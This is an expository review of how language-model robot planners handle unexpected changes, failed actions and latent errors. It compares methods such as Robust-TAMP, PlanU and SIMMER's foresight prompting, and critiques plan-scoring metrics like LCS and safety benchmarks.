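Two early systems introduced many of the methods for handling disruptions during a task. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gave a language model written reports on the scene and on whether each action had succeeded, which it used to choose the next step. *DoReMi* (2023) used a language model to generate the conditions that should hold during each step, such as the box staying in the robot's hands. A vision-language model checked these conditions while the robot moved, so the robot could stop and replan before the step ended.

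A plan can become wrong without any action failing, so replanning only after a failure isn't enough. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that opens a container and finds an object it didn't know about. The container opens as planned, and every remaining action may still work, but the plan now leaves out something the task requires.

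Their system, Robust-TAMP, checks the plan after each completed action, counting a pick and the placement that follows it as one. It goes through every object that the robot can see or remember and asks for a correction if at least one object meets this condition:

`not covered AND ((relevant AND not done) OR (not relevant AND blocking))`

An object is covered if the remaining plan already deals with it. It is relevant if the task concerns that type of object, and done if it is already where it belongs and has gone through any necessary steps, such as cooking. If the task is to put all the mugs in a box, a newly discovered mug on the table requires a correction to the plan unless the plan includes it. A phone requires one only if it is lying where a mug has to go.

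This rule relies on people to tell the system which types of object matter and where each belongs. In simulation, the system also receives the exact positions of visible objects. The rule works well for unexpected objects but would miss many unexpected object states. For example, a mug that is already in the box counts as done even if it is dirty, unless someone has added a check for dirt.

### Mugs, a phone and a grill

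Vijayakumar and colleagues tested two simulated tasks in 14 versions, with ten runs of each. In the kitchen task, a robot arm has to put groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a lidded box. The hidden object may be a phone or more groceries, and it may or may not be in the way. When a phone is out of the way, the plan should not change, so this version also tests whether a planner changes its plan unnecessarily.

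In the second task, the robot has to cook all the raw meat on a grill and serve all the cooked meat on a plate. When it opens the lid, it may find meat already inside. It has to take out any cooked meat immediately, before closing the lid again, or the next round will overcook it. Raw meat can stay and cook with the rest, so the robot can make that correction later.

The researchers compared Robust-TAMP with several earlier methods, all running on the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. OWL-TAMP makes its plan from the first view and never consults the model again. VLM-TAMP consults it again only after part of the plan has failed, and their version of Inner Monologue does so after every action. These are the results over both tasks, before the researchers added worked examples to the prompts:

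| Method | When it consults the model again | Success | Model calls per run | Planning time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-TAMP | Never | 12.1% | 6.3 | 730 s |
| VLM-TAMP | After a failure | 17.1% | 2.1 | 77 s |
| Inner Monologue | After every action | 43.6% | 14.4 | 956 s |
| Robust-TAMP | When an object requires it, or after a failure | 68.6% | 5.1 | 540 s |

The ranking fits the idea that robots should respond to what they observe, but the methods differ in many other ways. For example, Robust-TAMP gives the model a separate list of objects that the robot saw earlier and can no longer see, while Inner Monologue doesn't. Without that list, Robust-TAMP's success rate fell from 95% to 85% in the four main kitchen versions.

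A fairer test of the trigger is to have Robust-TAMP consult the model whenever any new object appears and keep everything else the same. In the kitchen, this change left success at 38 of 40 runs but raised the number of calls from 4.2 to 5.5 and planning time from 377 to 441 seconds. In the grill task, success fell from 26 to 23 of 30 runs, which could easily be chance. Consulting the model selectively therefore saved time but did not clearly improve success.

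Where the correction went mattered more. When the system always put new actions at the end of the plan, kitchen success fell to 52.5%, because the robot has to move a phone before it can put the mug in its place. Always putting them first gave 90% success in the kitchen but only 30% at the grill. Rewriting the rest of the plan, which gave 75% in the kitchen and 57% at the grill, was also worse than adding a correction to a plan that was mostly right.

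Even with a good trigger, the model can choose the wrong actions. Robust-TAMP completed only 22% of the grill runs until the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt. The examples came from other settings but showed the same kinds of ordering, including when to remove something before the next round. Its success rate then rose to 88% at the grill and 92.1% overall. The other methods received two of the three examples and improved by at most a few percentage points.

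The final success rate also depends heavily on a program that checks each proposed correction and rejects faulty ones. On its first attempt, the model correctly judged whether a correction was urgent in only 58.8% of cases, and in 10% when a phone was in the way in the main kitchen version. Of the 140 runs, 44 succeeded without a recorded error, 85 succeeded after at least one, and 11 failed.

### The time it takes to think

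With the worked examples, an average run took 449 seconds, and planning took 355 of them. A robot that stands still for most of a run is hard to sell, and the kitchen may change again while it waits.

While the model writes a correction, Robust-TAMP lets the robot carry on with actions that the correction can't affect. If a phone is blocking the mugs, the robot can still put groceries in the cupboard. This shortened the average wait for a correction only slightly, from 127 to 118 seconds in the kitchen and from 147 to 135 seconds at the grill. In one recorded run, the model took 142 seconds to write a correction, and the robot had only 7.5 seconds of useful work to do in the meantime.

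These times come from an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons at length on a single graphics card, so other models or hardware could be much faster. Testers should report the delay along with the success rate, and ideally keep the simulation running while the model generates a plan, because a correct plan that takes two minutes may come too late if the meat keeps cooking.

### Actions that fail at random

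In *PlanU*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied actions that fail at random and leave the world unchanged. In Blocksworld, each action failed 20% of the time. In the VirtualHome simulator, the robot failed to open appliances such as the microwave half the time.

PlanU, a method by Deng and colleagues, tries out many sequences of actions and records how well each one turns out. Some earlier methods of this type assume that an action always leads to its most common result. Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a certain profit of 0.9 and a 60% chance of a profit of 1. Such a method chooses the gamble, although it is worth only 0.6 on average. PlanU stores a range of results for each action and so learns to take the 0.9.

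With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the success rates in Blocksworld depended on the minimum number of actions:

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | 35.1% | 23.7% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| RAP, a search that assumes the most common result | 94.6% | 55.3% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| PlanU | 100% | 84.2% | 52.4% | 23.8% |

PlanU did better than the other methods, but its 23.8% success rate on the longest tasks suggests that it often failed to find the right plan. Random failures probably weren't the main obstacle on the longer tasks, because a robot that repeats failed actions would almost always succeed with the right plan and enough time. If each action works 80% of the time, the robot needs an average of 1.25 attempts per action, or ten for an eight-action plan.

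PlanU also returns to the starting state each time it tries a new sequence. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot can't restore a kitchen to its original state after every attempt.

A random failure and a real change in the environment require different responses. If the robot's hand slips on the microwave door, the plan is still correct and the robot should pull again. If someone has locked the door, pulling again won't work, and the robot has to find a key or heat the food on the stove. Both cases begin with the same failed action, so a planner that receives only the word "Failure" can't tell them apart at first.

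Repeated failures do provide evidence. Let *p* be the chance that an unlocked door fails to open on one pull, and *q* the chance, before the robot has tried, that the door is locked. After *k* failed pulls, the probability that it is locked is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ)

Suppose that 5% of doors are locked and that 20% of pulls fail by chance. After one failure, the probability that the door is locked is 21%, after two it is 57%, and after three it is 87%. It makes sense for the robot to try again once or twice and then look for another way. But if half of all pulls fail by chance, as in VirtualHome, the probability that the door is locked is still only 30% after three failures, so the robot should try more times before looking for another way.

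A tester can check whether a planner retries and changes its plan at the right times by preparing two versions of a food-heating task. In both, the robot's first pull on the microwave door fails to open it. In the first version, the second pull works. In the second version, the microwave is locked but the stove is available. A planner that only retries will get stuck in the second version, while one that abandons its plan after a single failure will carry the food to the stove unnecessarily in the first.

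## Scoring plans, including those that run and still fail

If someone locks the microwave while a robot is heating food, the outcome is easy to score, because the food ends up either hot or cold. A plan to fill two gift baskets with cookies is harder to score if the cookies burn, because the robot can complete every step and still produce baskets that nobody should give away. Testers have judged plans by asking people or language models, comparing them with a reference plan, and running them in a simulator. The same plan can pass under one method and fail under another.

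### Judgement by people and by language models

Researchers use human judgement to check the other methods because a person can accept an unusual order of steps and still object to a burnt cookie in a gift basket. Human judgement is slow, though, and people often disagree when the question is vague. In *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly* (2025), three people compared 30 pairs of robot plans and chose the better plan or a tie. All three agreed on only 27% of the pairs, compared with the 11% expected from random answers. A narrower question, such as "Does any basket contain a burnt cookie?", should produce more agreement.

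Language models can judge thousands of plans at little cost. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compared several models' verdicts with human verdicts on 720 samples. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human verdict 92.22% of the time when it had a reference answer and 80.83% of the time when it didn't. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the right response itself, so it may pass a plan that packs burnt cookies as presents if it fails to identify the burning as a problem.

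A language model judge can also agree well with people overall but less well on particular aspects of a plan. Liu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of household plans with human ratings on eight aspects of quality. The models' average matched the human score exactly in at least 60% of cases on six aspects, but in fewer than 60% on physical plausibility and effectiveness. Those two aspects matter most when a change has made the usual plan fail, so testers should measure a judge's agreement with people separately on changed cases.

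### Similarity to a reference plan

A cheaper method compares the planner's steps with those of a reference plan. The usual measure is the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the longer plan gives a normalised score between 0 and 1:

normalised LCS = length of LCS / length of the longer plan

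A shorter version of the gift-basket task leaves out the bows and walking. Each of the four baskets gets a cookie, a piece of cheese and a candle, and each item takes one step to grab and one to place. The familiar plan therefore has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 steps. With two burnt cookies, the reference plan leaves out four of these steps and has 20. In this example, two steps match only if they name the same action and the same numbered objects.

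The familiar plan contains all 20 steps of the reference plan in the right order, plus the four that pack the burnt cookies. It scores 20/24, or 0.83, even though it is wrong.

A correct plan could have the same 20 steps as the reference but fill the baskets in reverse order. The two plans would fill any two baskets in opposite orders, so a common subsequence could include steps from only one basket. The fullest baskets take six steps each, so this plan would score 6/20, or 0.30.

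| Plan | Correct? | LCS | Longer plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan, with burnt cookies in two baskets | No | 20 | 24 | 0.83 |
| Reference order, but good cookies in the first two baskets | Yes | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Same steps as the reference, but baskets in reverse order | Yes | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |

If a change removes *k* steps from a familiar plan of *n* steps, the familiar plan is now wrong but still scores (*n* − *k*)/*n*. This score is higher for longer tasks and for changes that remove fewer steps.

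Other ways of counting have similar faults. *HELP* (2025), which presents a household planner, also measures the longest unbroken run of matching steps. In this example, that run is 16 steps for the wrong plan and six for the correct plan in reverse order. Another version of its measures compares only the types of action, not the objects. It would give full marks to the reversed plan, but also to a plan that packed the two burnt cookies and left out the good ones.

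In ActPlan-1K, Su and colleagues match steps by meaning. A small language model compares each pair of steps, and they match if their similarity is above 0.8. This avoids penalizing a planner for its choice of words, but the comparison may overlook the numbers that distinguish one cookie or basket from another. If it ignored all of them, the reversed plan would score 16/20, or 0.80, which is still below the wrong plan's score. The scorer would also treat a burnt cookie the same as a good one.

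Adding reference plans helps only a little. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) generates five reference plans for each problem and compares the planner's answer with the most similar one. But a robot can pack the ten usable items in any order, so there are 10! (about 3.6 million) correct sequences, even if each item has a fixed basket.

Measures also differ in how they treat the order of steps. *Multi-Agent Planning Using Visual Language Models* (2024) introduced a measure that tolerates different orders, because some tasks, such as putting on a pair of shoes, can be done in more than one order. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, modified that measure to account for order and penalize extra steps. On 79 plans, the modified measure agreed with human ratings at least as closely as a language-model judge did.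 Both approaches are reasonable, because a robot can handle two baskets in either order but has to wash a dirty plate before serving food on it. Comparing plans isn't enough to determine whether a difference in order matters.

Similarity can still rank planners roughly. The four models that Su and colleagues tested come in the same order by normalised LCS as by human judgement:

| Model | Normalised LCS | Plans that people judged correct |
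|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 6.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.48 | 18.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.55 | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.67 | 29.1% |

Gemini's plans matched two thirds of the reference on average, but fewer than a third of the plans achieved the goal. The similarity scores also combine normal and changed cases, so they don't measure how well any model adapted.

### A trained classifier

Su and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the human verdict. They started with BLEURT, a language model designed to imitate people's ratings of text, and trained it on pairs of plans. Each pair contained a reference plan and either a correct plan, a faulty plan from a VLM, or a reference plan with its steps shuffled.

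| Source of the plans | Accuracy, validation set | Accuracy, test set | Correlation with people, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3% | 80.2% | 0.321 |
| GPT-4V | 81.5% | 76.5% | 0.367 |

An accuracy of 81.5% is less impressive given how few plans were correct. People accepted only 22.3% of GPT-4V's plans overall, so rejecting every plan would be right about 78% of the time on a typical sample. The classifier's accuracy of 76.5% on the test set is slightly lower. It did better on Gemini's plans, where rejecting every plan would be right about 71% of the time.

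The correlation in the last column, called the Matthews correlation coefficient, corrects for this imbalance. If TP and TN are the numbers of plans that the classifier rightly accepts and rejects, and FP and FN are the numbers that it wrongly accepts and rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. By convention, a classifier that rejects every plan also gets 0. Suppose that 22 of 100 plans are correct, and a classifier accepts seven of them along with four of the 78 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and its correlation is 0.35, both close to the published figures for GPT-4V. Yet it rejects 15 of the 22 correct plans.

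The sample is also small. All the accuracies are consistent with sets of 81 plans, so the difference between 81.5% and 76.5% is only four plans. Training on shuffled plans may have led the classifier to penalize any unusual order, which is also the main fault of the LCS. Su and colleagues expect more training data to bring the classifier's scores closer to human ratings, but it can't yet replace human judges.

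### Checking what the plan does to the world

Running the plan in a simulator and checking the result avoids these problems. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, reported executability, normalised LCS and the correctness of the final state. Their executability score is the percentage of steps that run before the plan fails. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* counts a plan as executable only if it runs to the end. A 20-step plan that fails at its last step scores 95% by the 2022 definition and zero by the newer one, so testers need to state which they use.

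A check of the final state accepts plans that handle the gift baskets in any order, and it rejects the familiar plan as long as the goal excludes burnt cookies. But the check can miss a mistake made along the way, as with the dirty plates in DynAfford. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate.

They solve this by attaching each safety condition to an action. For example, the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it, and the stove must be turned off at some point after the robot turns it on. *SafeRelBench* (2026) likewise distinguishes a safe process from a safe final state.

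In IS-Bench's 161 simulated household scenarios, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the triggered safety conditions, such as turning off the stove, that applied after an action, but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a planner can infer the later conditions from its past actions, while the earlier ones depend more on what it sees. The earlier conditions are therefore particularly relevant to changed cases.

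### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a test for latent failures, which are errors that let a plan continue but spoil its result. They collected cooking instructions from wikiHow and Instructables, used GPT-5.4 to extract the actions and objects, and corrected the output by hand. The resulting kitchen has 77 actions, 262 objects and about 46,800 plausible ways to combine them.

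The test uses text only. The planner receives a cooking task, a list of objects with their states and locations, and the preconditions and effects of every action. It writes the whole plan in advance. The 100 tasks range from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. A program then evaluates each plan:

1. Before each action, it checks the preconditions. If the robot tries to grab an egg while holding a bowl, the program records an immediate failure.
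2. It updates the state of the kitchen, including changes that nobody can see. Raw meat contaminates a cutting board, and the board contaminates the next food that touches it.
3. After the last action, it inspects the kitchen. It records a latent failure for food that is contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and for any appliance that is still on.

In the main example, a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but the salad isn't safe to eat.

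Lu, Zhang and Zhang call a latent failure irreversible if no later action can repair it. The contaminated salad is an irreversible failure, but soup without salt is reversible because the robot can still add some. Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on the dish. The program doesn't count contamination if the robot later cooks the food, so vegetables from the same board would be fine in a soup. By this definition, a burnt cookie in a basket is a reversible failure until someone gives the basket away.

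The test can't confirm that the robot made the right dish, because the published algorithm takes the plan and the kitchen as input, but not the recipe. None of the checks it lists would detect that the robot forgot the baking powder in a cake, which is one of the researchers' own examples of a latent failure. Some of the rules are also debatable. For example, eggs start out dirty, and the researchers expect the robot to wash them before cracking them, which many cooks never do.

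### How many plans run and still fail

Lu, Zhang and Zhang tested six language models. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many plans had a latent failure but no immediate one. All numbers are out of 100.

| Model | Free of error | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Latent failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
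| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 |

At most 17% of any model's plans were free of error, and up to 56% contained a latent failure. The program keeps going after an immediate failure, so the same plan can count as having both kinds. In 43 of GPT-5.4's 56 plans with latent failures, the robot would also have met an action it couldn't carry out. Only the other 13 would have run from start to finish without any sign of trouble.

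Those 13 failed plans make up half of the 26 GPT-5.4 plans that would have run to the end. For Gemini 3 Flash, 17 of 34 such plans failed. Testing only whether plans could run would therefore have doubled the count of good plans for both models.

The most common cause of latent failures was failing to track how contamination spreads from one object to another. Models also left out precautions that recipes don't mention, and did not turn off the stove or oven once the food was ready. The most common cause of immediate failures was failing to account for the robot's physical limits, such as being able to hold only one object.

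These results don't show the models at their best, because the baseline runs used GPT-5.4's low reasoning setting and had extended reasoning off for Claude, Llama and Qwen. The recipes are also ordinary, so the scores don't measure how well the models adapt to changes. But a tester can use the same method for changed cases by adding a final check for burnt cookies in the baskets.

Feedback during the task doesn't prevent latent failures. Lu, Zhang and Zhang also ran GPT-5.4 with ReAct, a closed-loop method in which the model writes its reasoning, acts and observes the result. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The program reported failed actions but not contamination, and the extra actions created more opportunities for contamination. ReAct had the fewest immediate failures of the methods for which the researchers report this count,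 yet only 10% of its plans were error-free, compared with 13% for plain one-shot planning.

### Simulating consequences before each step

To reduce latent failures, Lu, Zhang and Zhang wrote a longer prompt that makes the model predict the consequences of each action before adding it to the plan. They call this "counterfactual foresight simulation". The model has to keep track of what the robot is holding and which containers are open, check the action's preconditions, and work out what the action will change. It also has to look for food-safety hazards and check that everything ends in a safe state. If a check fails, the model revises the step.

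In one task, GPT-5.4 originally had the robot handle raw bacon, then touch bread with unwashed hands, and leave the stove on. With the new prompt, the robot handled the bread and parmesan before the bacon and turned off the stove before serving.

| Model | Latent failures per plan | Reduction | Plans with a latent failure | Plans free of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 → 0.30 | 72% | 29 → 20 | 11 → 52 |
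| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 → 0.34 | 69% | 56 → 17 | 13 → 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 → 0.37 | 26% | 32 → 24 | 17 → 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.66 → 1.23 | 26% | 48 → 35 | 1 → 26 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 → 1.32 | 24% | 46 → 37 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 → 0.92 | 16% | 52 → 43 | 0 → 0 |

The headline reductions, up to 72% in latent failures and 75% in irreversible ones, both come from Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages are based on the total number of failures, and one plan can contain several. The number of Claude's plans with any latent failure fell by only about a third, and the number with any irreversible failure fell from 28 to 16.

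GPT-5.4 and Claude improved most with the new prompt, but the researchers also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude in those runs. The other four models kept their settings, and their latent failures fell by 16% to 26%. That range is a better estimate of the prompt's own effect, although stronger models might benefit more from the prompt.

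The prompt also reveals part of the test, because its examples of hazards, such as unwashed hands, a shared cutting board and uncooked eggs, are close to what the program checks. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the instructions for tracking states, its latent failures stayed about the same, at 1.13 per plan. With only the safety checks, they fell to 0.55. So the safety checks reduced latent failures on their own, but state tracking reduced them only when combined with those checks. A stricter test would use the same reasoning setting throughout and include hazards that the prompt doesn't mention.

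A simpler method did nearly as well as foresight on latent failures. The model wrote a plan, reviewed it against a checklist and corrected it once. This reduced Claude's latent failures to 0.26 per plan, slightly fewer than with foresight, and GPT-5.4's to 0.40. Foresight was much better at preventing immediate failures.

With foresight, the number of Claude's plans that would run to the end rose from 15 to 65, and the number of those with a latent failure rose from 4 to 13. The share of completed plans with a latent failure fell from 27% to 20%, but a household would see more spoiled meals because the robot would no longer get stuck before serving them.

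### Why success and safety need separate scores

A robot can do exactly what someone asked and still create a danger, so a single score for success isn't enough. Contamination ruins a salad, so the task itself fails, but a robot that leaves the toaster on has still made the toast.

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) gives 150 household tasks separate goals for success and safety. In a toast task, success means the bread is on the plate, and safety means the toaster is off. The task also changes the bread's usual location by starting with it already in the toaster. The paper reports that one planner assumed the bread was on the kitchen table, although the description gave its actual location.

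The study compared one-shot planning, where the model produces the whole plan at once, with closed-loop planning, where it plans step by step. It also tested a version of closed-loop planning in which the model writes down its reasoning and gets a second attempt after criticism from the stronger GPT-4.1. The study used 100 tasks from the VirtualHome simulator and 50 from BEHAVIOR.

| Model and method | VirtualHome: successful | VirtualHome: successful and safe | BEHAVIOR: successful | BEHAVIOR: successful and safe |
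|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini, one go | 10% | 8% | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, step by step | 42% | 24% | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, with a critic | 54% | 38% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, one go | 9% | 6% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B, step by step | 41% | 25% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, with a critic | 55% | 31% | 60% | 56% |

In VirtualHome, planning step by step raised GPT-4.1-Mini's successes from 10 to 42 and its safe successes from 8 to 24. But 18 of the 42 successes were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 10 from planning in one go. The success rate counts these 18 unsafe results as successes, and the safe success rate doesn't distinguish dangerous outcomes from simple failures among the other 76 tasks.

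Sadhu and colleagues use "safety rate" for the share of plans that are both successful and safe. "Safe success" is a clearer name, because plans that fail to run also lower the rate. GPT-4.1-Mini scored 8%, but only 13 of the 100 plans it produced in one go could run at all, so the score does not mean that the other 92% were dangerous.

The VirtualHome scores also combine 70 ordinary tasks with 30 harmful instructions that the robot should refuse, such as washing a computer mouse in the sink. Refusals need their own score because the combined one can hide how rarely a planner refuses. With the critic, GPT-4.1-Mini completed 52 of the ordinary tasks, 36 of them safely, but correctly refused only about two of the harmful instructions.

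Measuring how well a planner avoids danger when its plans don't run requires another method. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, wrote 12,279 tasks in which an action is dangerous only under certain conditions. Putting a knife on the table, for example, adds one to a danger counter if a child is nearby. The planner knows about the child but not about the counter. They report three main scores:

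- **Feasibility (F):** the share of plans that run and reach the goal.
- **Safety (S):** the share that also leave the danger counter at zero.
- **Safety intention (SI):** the share that leave the counter at zero when the evaluation program makes every missing precondition true, so that even a faulty plan can continue.

On 1,044 of the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a feasible plan 99.6% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Llama 3.2 3B almost never wrote a feasible plan, yet it scored 41.4% on safety intention, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50.3%. Across 23 models, the safety score was close to feasibility multiplied by safety intention, so a low safety score can come from poor planning, poor judgment of danger or both. Safety intention is meaningful only alongside feasibility, because a planner that does nothing triggers no danger and gets a perfect score.

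A tester could likewise add a counter for the gift baskets that goes up whenever the robot puts a burnt cookie in one. A similar counter would detect the apple on the stained plate, because wiping the plate afterwards doesn't reset the count.

### A recommended set of scores

The following scores cover the main ways a plan can succeed or fail. Testers should report each separately for normal and changed cases, ideally for matched pairs of the same task.

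| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The share of all plans that achieve the whole goal, in any valid order |
| Executability | The share of all plans that run to the end |
| Latent failure | The share of executable plans that contain an error the robot would not detect, with irreversible errors listed separately |
| Safe success | The share of all plans that achieve the goal without breaking a safety condition at any step |
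| Unnecessary precautions | The share of normal cases in which the planner adds steps that only the changed case needs |

The last score is included because goal checks rarely penalize a planner for washing clean dishes along with the dirty ones. For safety, it also helps to report the number of runs in each of four groups, as *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) does: successful and safe, successful but unsafe, failed but safe, and failed and unsafe.

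A simulator can calculate most of these scores if someone has written the right conditions. People should also read a random sample of the plans it accepts and rejects, in case a condition is missing, and the tester should report how often they agree with the simulator. Similarity to a reference plan is best used during development, to show which steps a planner has changed. For the familiar gift-basket plan, the similarity score of 0.83 is much less useful than knowing that the plan runs to the end and puts burnt cookies in two baskets.

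## Finding out whether a memorised procedure caused the failure

A planner that packs burnt cookies into gift baskets may have reproduced the usual procedure without checking whether it still applied. But it would write the same plan if it had mistaken the burnt cookies for chocolate ones. A lower score on changed cases fits both explanations and several others, so a tester has to rule out the alternatives before attributing the failure to a memorised procedure.

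| Rival explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer plan | Emptying the microwave before cleaning it takes extra steps, and the planner forgets to open the door | Compare with normal tasks whose plans are equally long |
| Misread image | The planner takes the burnt cookies for chocolate ones | State the condition in words |
| Unclear instruction | The planner assumes that every basket must have a cookie, whatever its condition | Ask several people to plan from the same instruction |
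| Missing knowledge | The planner treats vinegar as a way to melt ice | Ask about the fact in a separate question |

### How much of the drop plan length could explain

The changed plans in ActPlan-1K average 31.93 steps, compared with 23.95 for the unchanged plans, so they offer more chances for error. Su and colleagues did not estimate the size of this effect, but their averages allow a rough calculation.

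Suppose that every step is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps is then correct with probability *p*ⁿ. The normal score is about *p* to the power 23.95 and the changed score about *p* to the power 31.93, so

changed score = (normal score)^(31.93/23.95)

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.0% on normal cases, which corresponds to getting about 95.4% of steps right. At that rate, it should score 21.9% on the longer plans even if the changes don't make individual steps harder.

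| Model | Normal score | Predicted changed score | Observed changed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 21.9% | 22.8% | +0.9 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.2% | 13.4% | 10.2% | −3.2 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | +0.5 points |
| GPT-4V | 29.1% | 19.3% | 9.4% | −9.9 points |

Length alone could explain most of the drop in three of the four models. Assuming the judges scored 127 changed cases, as the percentages suggest, GPT-4V would have written about 25 correct plans if only length mattered, but it wrote 12. The other three models were within about four plans of the number expected from length.

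The newer scores from Wang and colleagues show a similar pattern. With the same average lengths, the formula's predictions are within 2.5 points of the observed scores for five of their seven models. For GaLa, it predicts 37.1%, and the observed score is 37.2%. GPT-4o scored about eight points below the formula's prediction, and DeepSeek-VL2 more than eight points above.

The formula's assumptions are crude. Errors tend to come in groups, because a planner that is wrong about where the sink is will get every step at the sink wrong. The averages combine short and long plans, and the formula treats a step in a changed case as no harder than any other. A good match also doesn't rule out memorised procedures. Gemini could have failed some plans by following a memorised procedure and made up for those failures because the changed activities happened to be easier.

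GPT-4V's shortfall may also arise because its accuracy falls faster with plan length than the formula allows. Su and colleagues found that correctness fell steeply with plan length for all four models, and that Gemini stayed more accurate than GPT-4V on long plans. Comparing GPT-4V's changed cases with normal cases of the same length would show whether this is the reason, without any formula.

### Removing the pictures and adding words

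Su and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro some of the task descriptions without the pictures. They used 40 normal activities and 20 changed ones.

| Cases | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures | Mean plan length with pictures | Mean plan length without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.0% (18 of 40) | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 23.75 steps | 48.48 steps |
| Changed | 20.0% (4 of 20) | 15.0% (3 of 20) | 33.30 steps | 60.95 steps |

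The results on the changed cases differ by only one plan, which is far too little to show whether pictures matter more or less when the situation changes.

The task description mentions the change, so Gemini could know about the burnt cookies without seeing them, and a larger sample would not fix this flaw in the design. The pictures seem to have helped mainly with the layout of the home. Without them, Gemini didn't know there was a sink it could use unless the description mentioned one. It also added repetitive walking steps and invented object states that needed attention, which helps explain why its plans were about twice as long.

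Removing pictures can therefore show that a planner uses them for something, as it did for most models in AsgardBench, but not that it uses them to check for the change. A better test for a misread picture is to keep the picture and add a sentence such as "Two of the cookies are burnt" to a case that doesn't already mention this. If the planner then succeeds, it could handle the condition once told about it. The DynAfford comparison with true object states followed the same principle.

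The added sentence has to state the object's condition as well as its presence. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a test in which vision-language models control a simulated body, the models almost always recognized a target object once it was properly in view.

### Unclear instructions and missing knowledge

A planner that gets a low score may have followed a sensible interpretation that the tester didn't have in mind. Pourasghari and colleagues describe a plan whose automatic score was close to zero. It used a different visible object from the reference plan, but was arguably a reasonable reading of the instruction. In 3 of 12 cases, by contrast, the planner went ahead despite a physical constraint that should have stopped it. Both kinds of plan score low, but only the second kind could come from a memorised procedure.

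The tester can ask several people to plan from the same instruction, as when writing a changed case. If their plans differ too, the instruction caused the failure.

A separate question can test whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the model whose plan used vinegar on ice also recommends vinegar when asked how to melt ice, it lacks a fact, and paying more attention to the situation would not have helped. The question should not suggest its own answer. "Which of these foods would you give as a present?" followed by a list is better than "Are burnt cookies a bad present?", which encourages a yes.

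### The same problem in different words

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that everyday chores are poor tests of planning because it is hard to tell whether a model is working out a plan or recalling one. PlanBench therefore includes versions of Blocksworld that keep the same rules but replace the original words with misleading words or random strings.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives a vocabulary of the misleading kind:

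| Original term | Renamed term |
|---|---|
| Pick up | Attack |
| Unstack | Feast |
| Put down | Succumb |
| Stack | Overcome |
| Hand empty | Harmony |
| On top of | Craves |

The earlier four-step plan for putting the orange block on the blue one becomes feast, succumb, attack and overcome. Both versions are equally easy for a symbolic planner because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects. A model that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the renamed version.

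The language model in that paper, trained on planning problems with ordinary names, produced no valid plans for the renamed problems. It tended to revert to the original Blocksworld actions, even though the prompt no longer contained them. This is strong evidence that it had learned a procedure tied to particular words.

Newer general-purpose models do far better. Corrêa and colleagues took 360 new problems from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and replaced every name with a random string.

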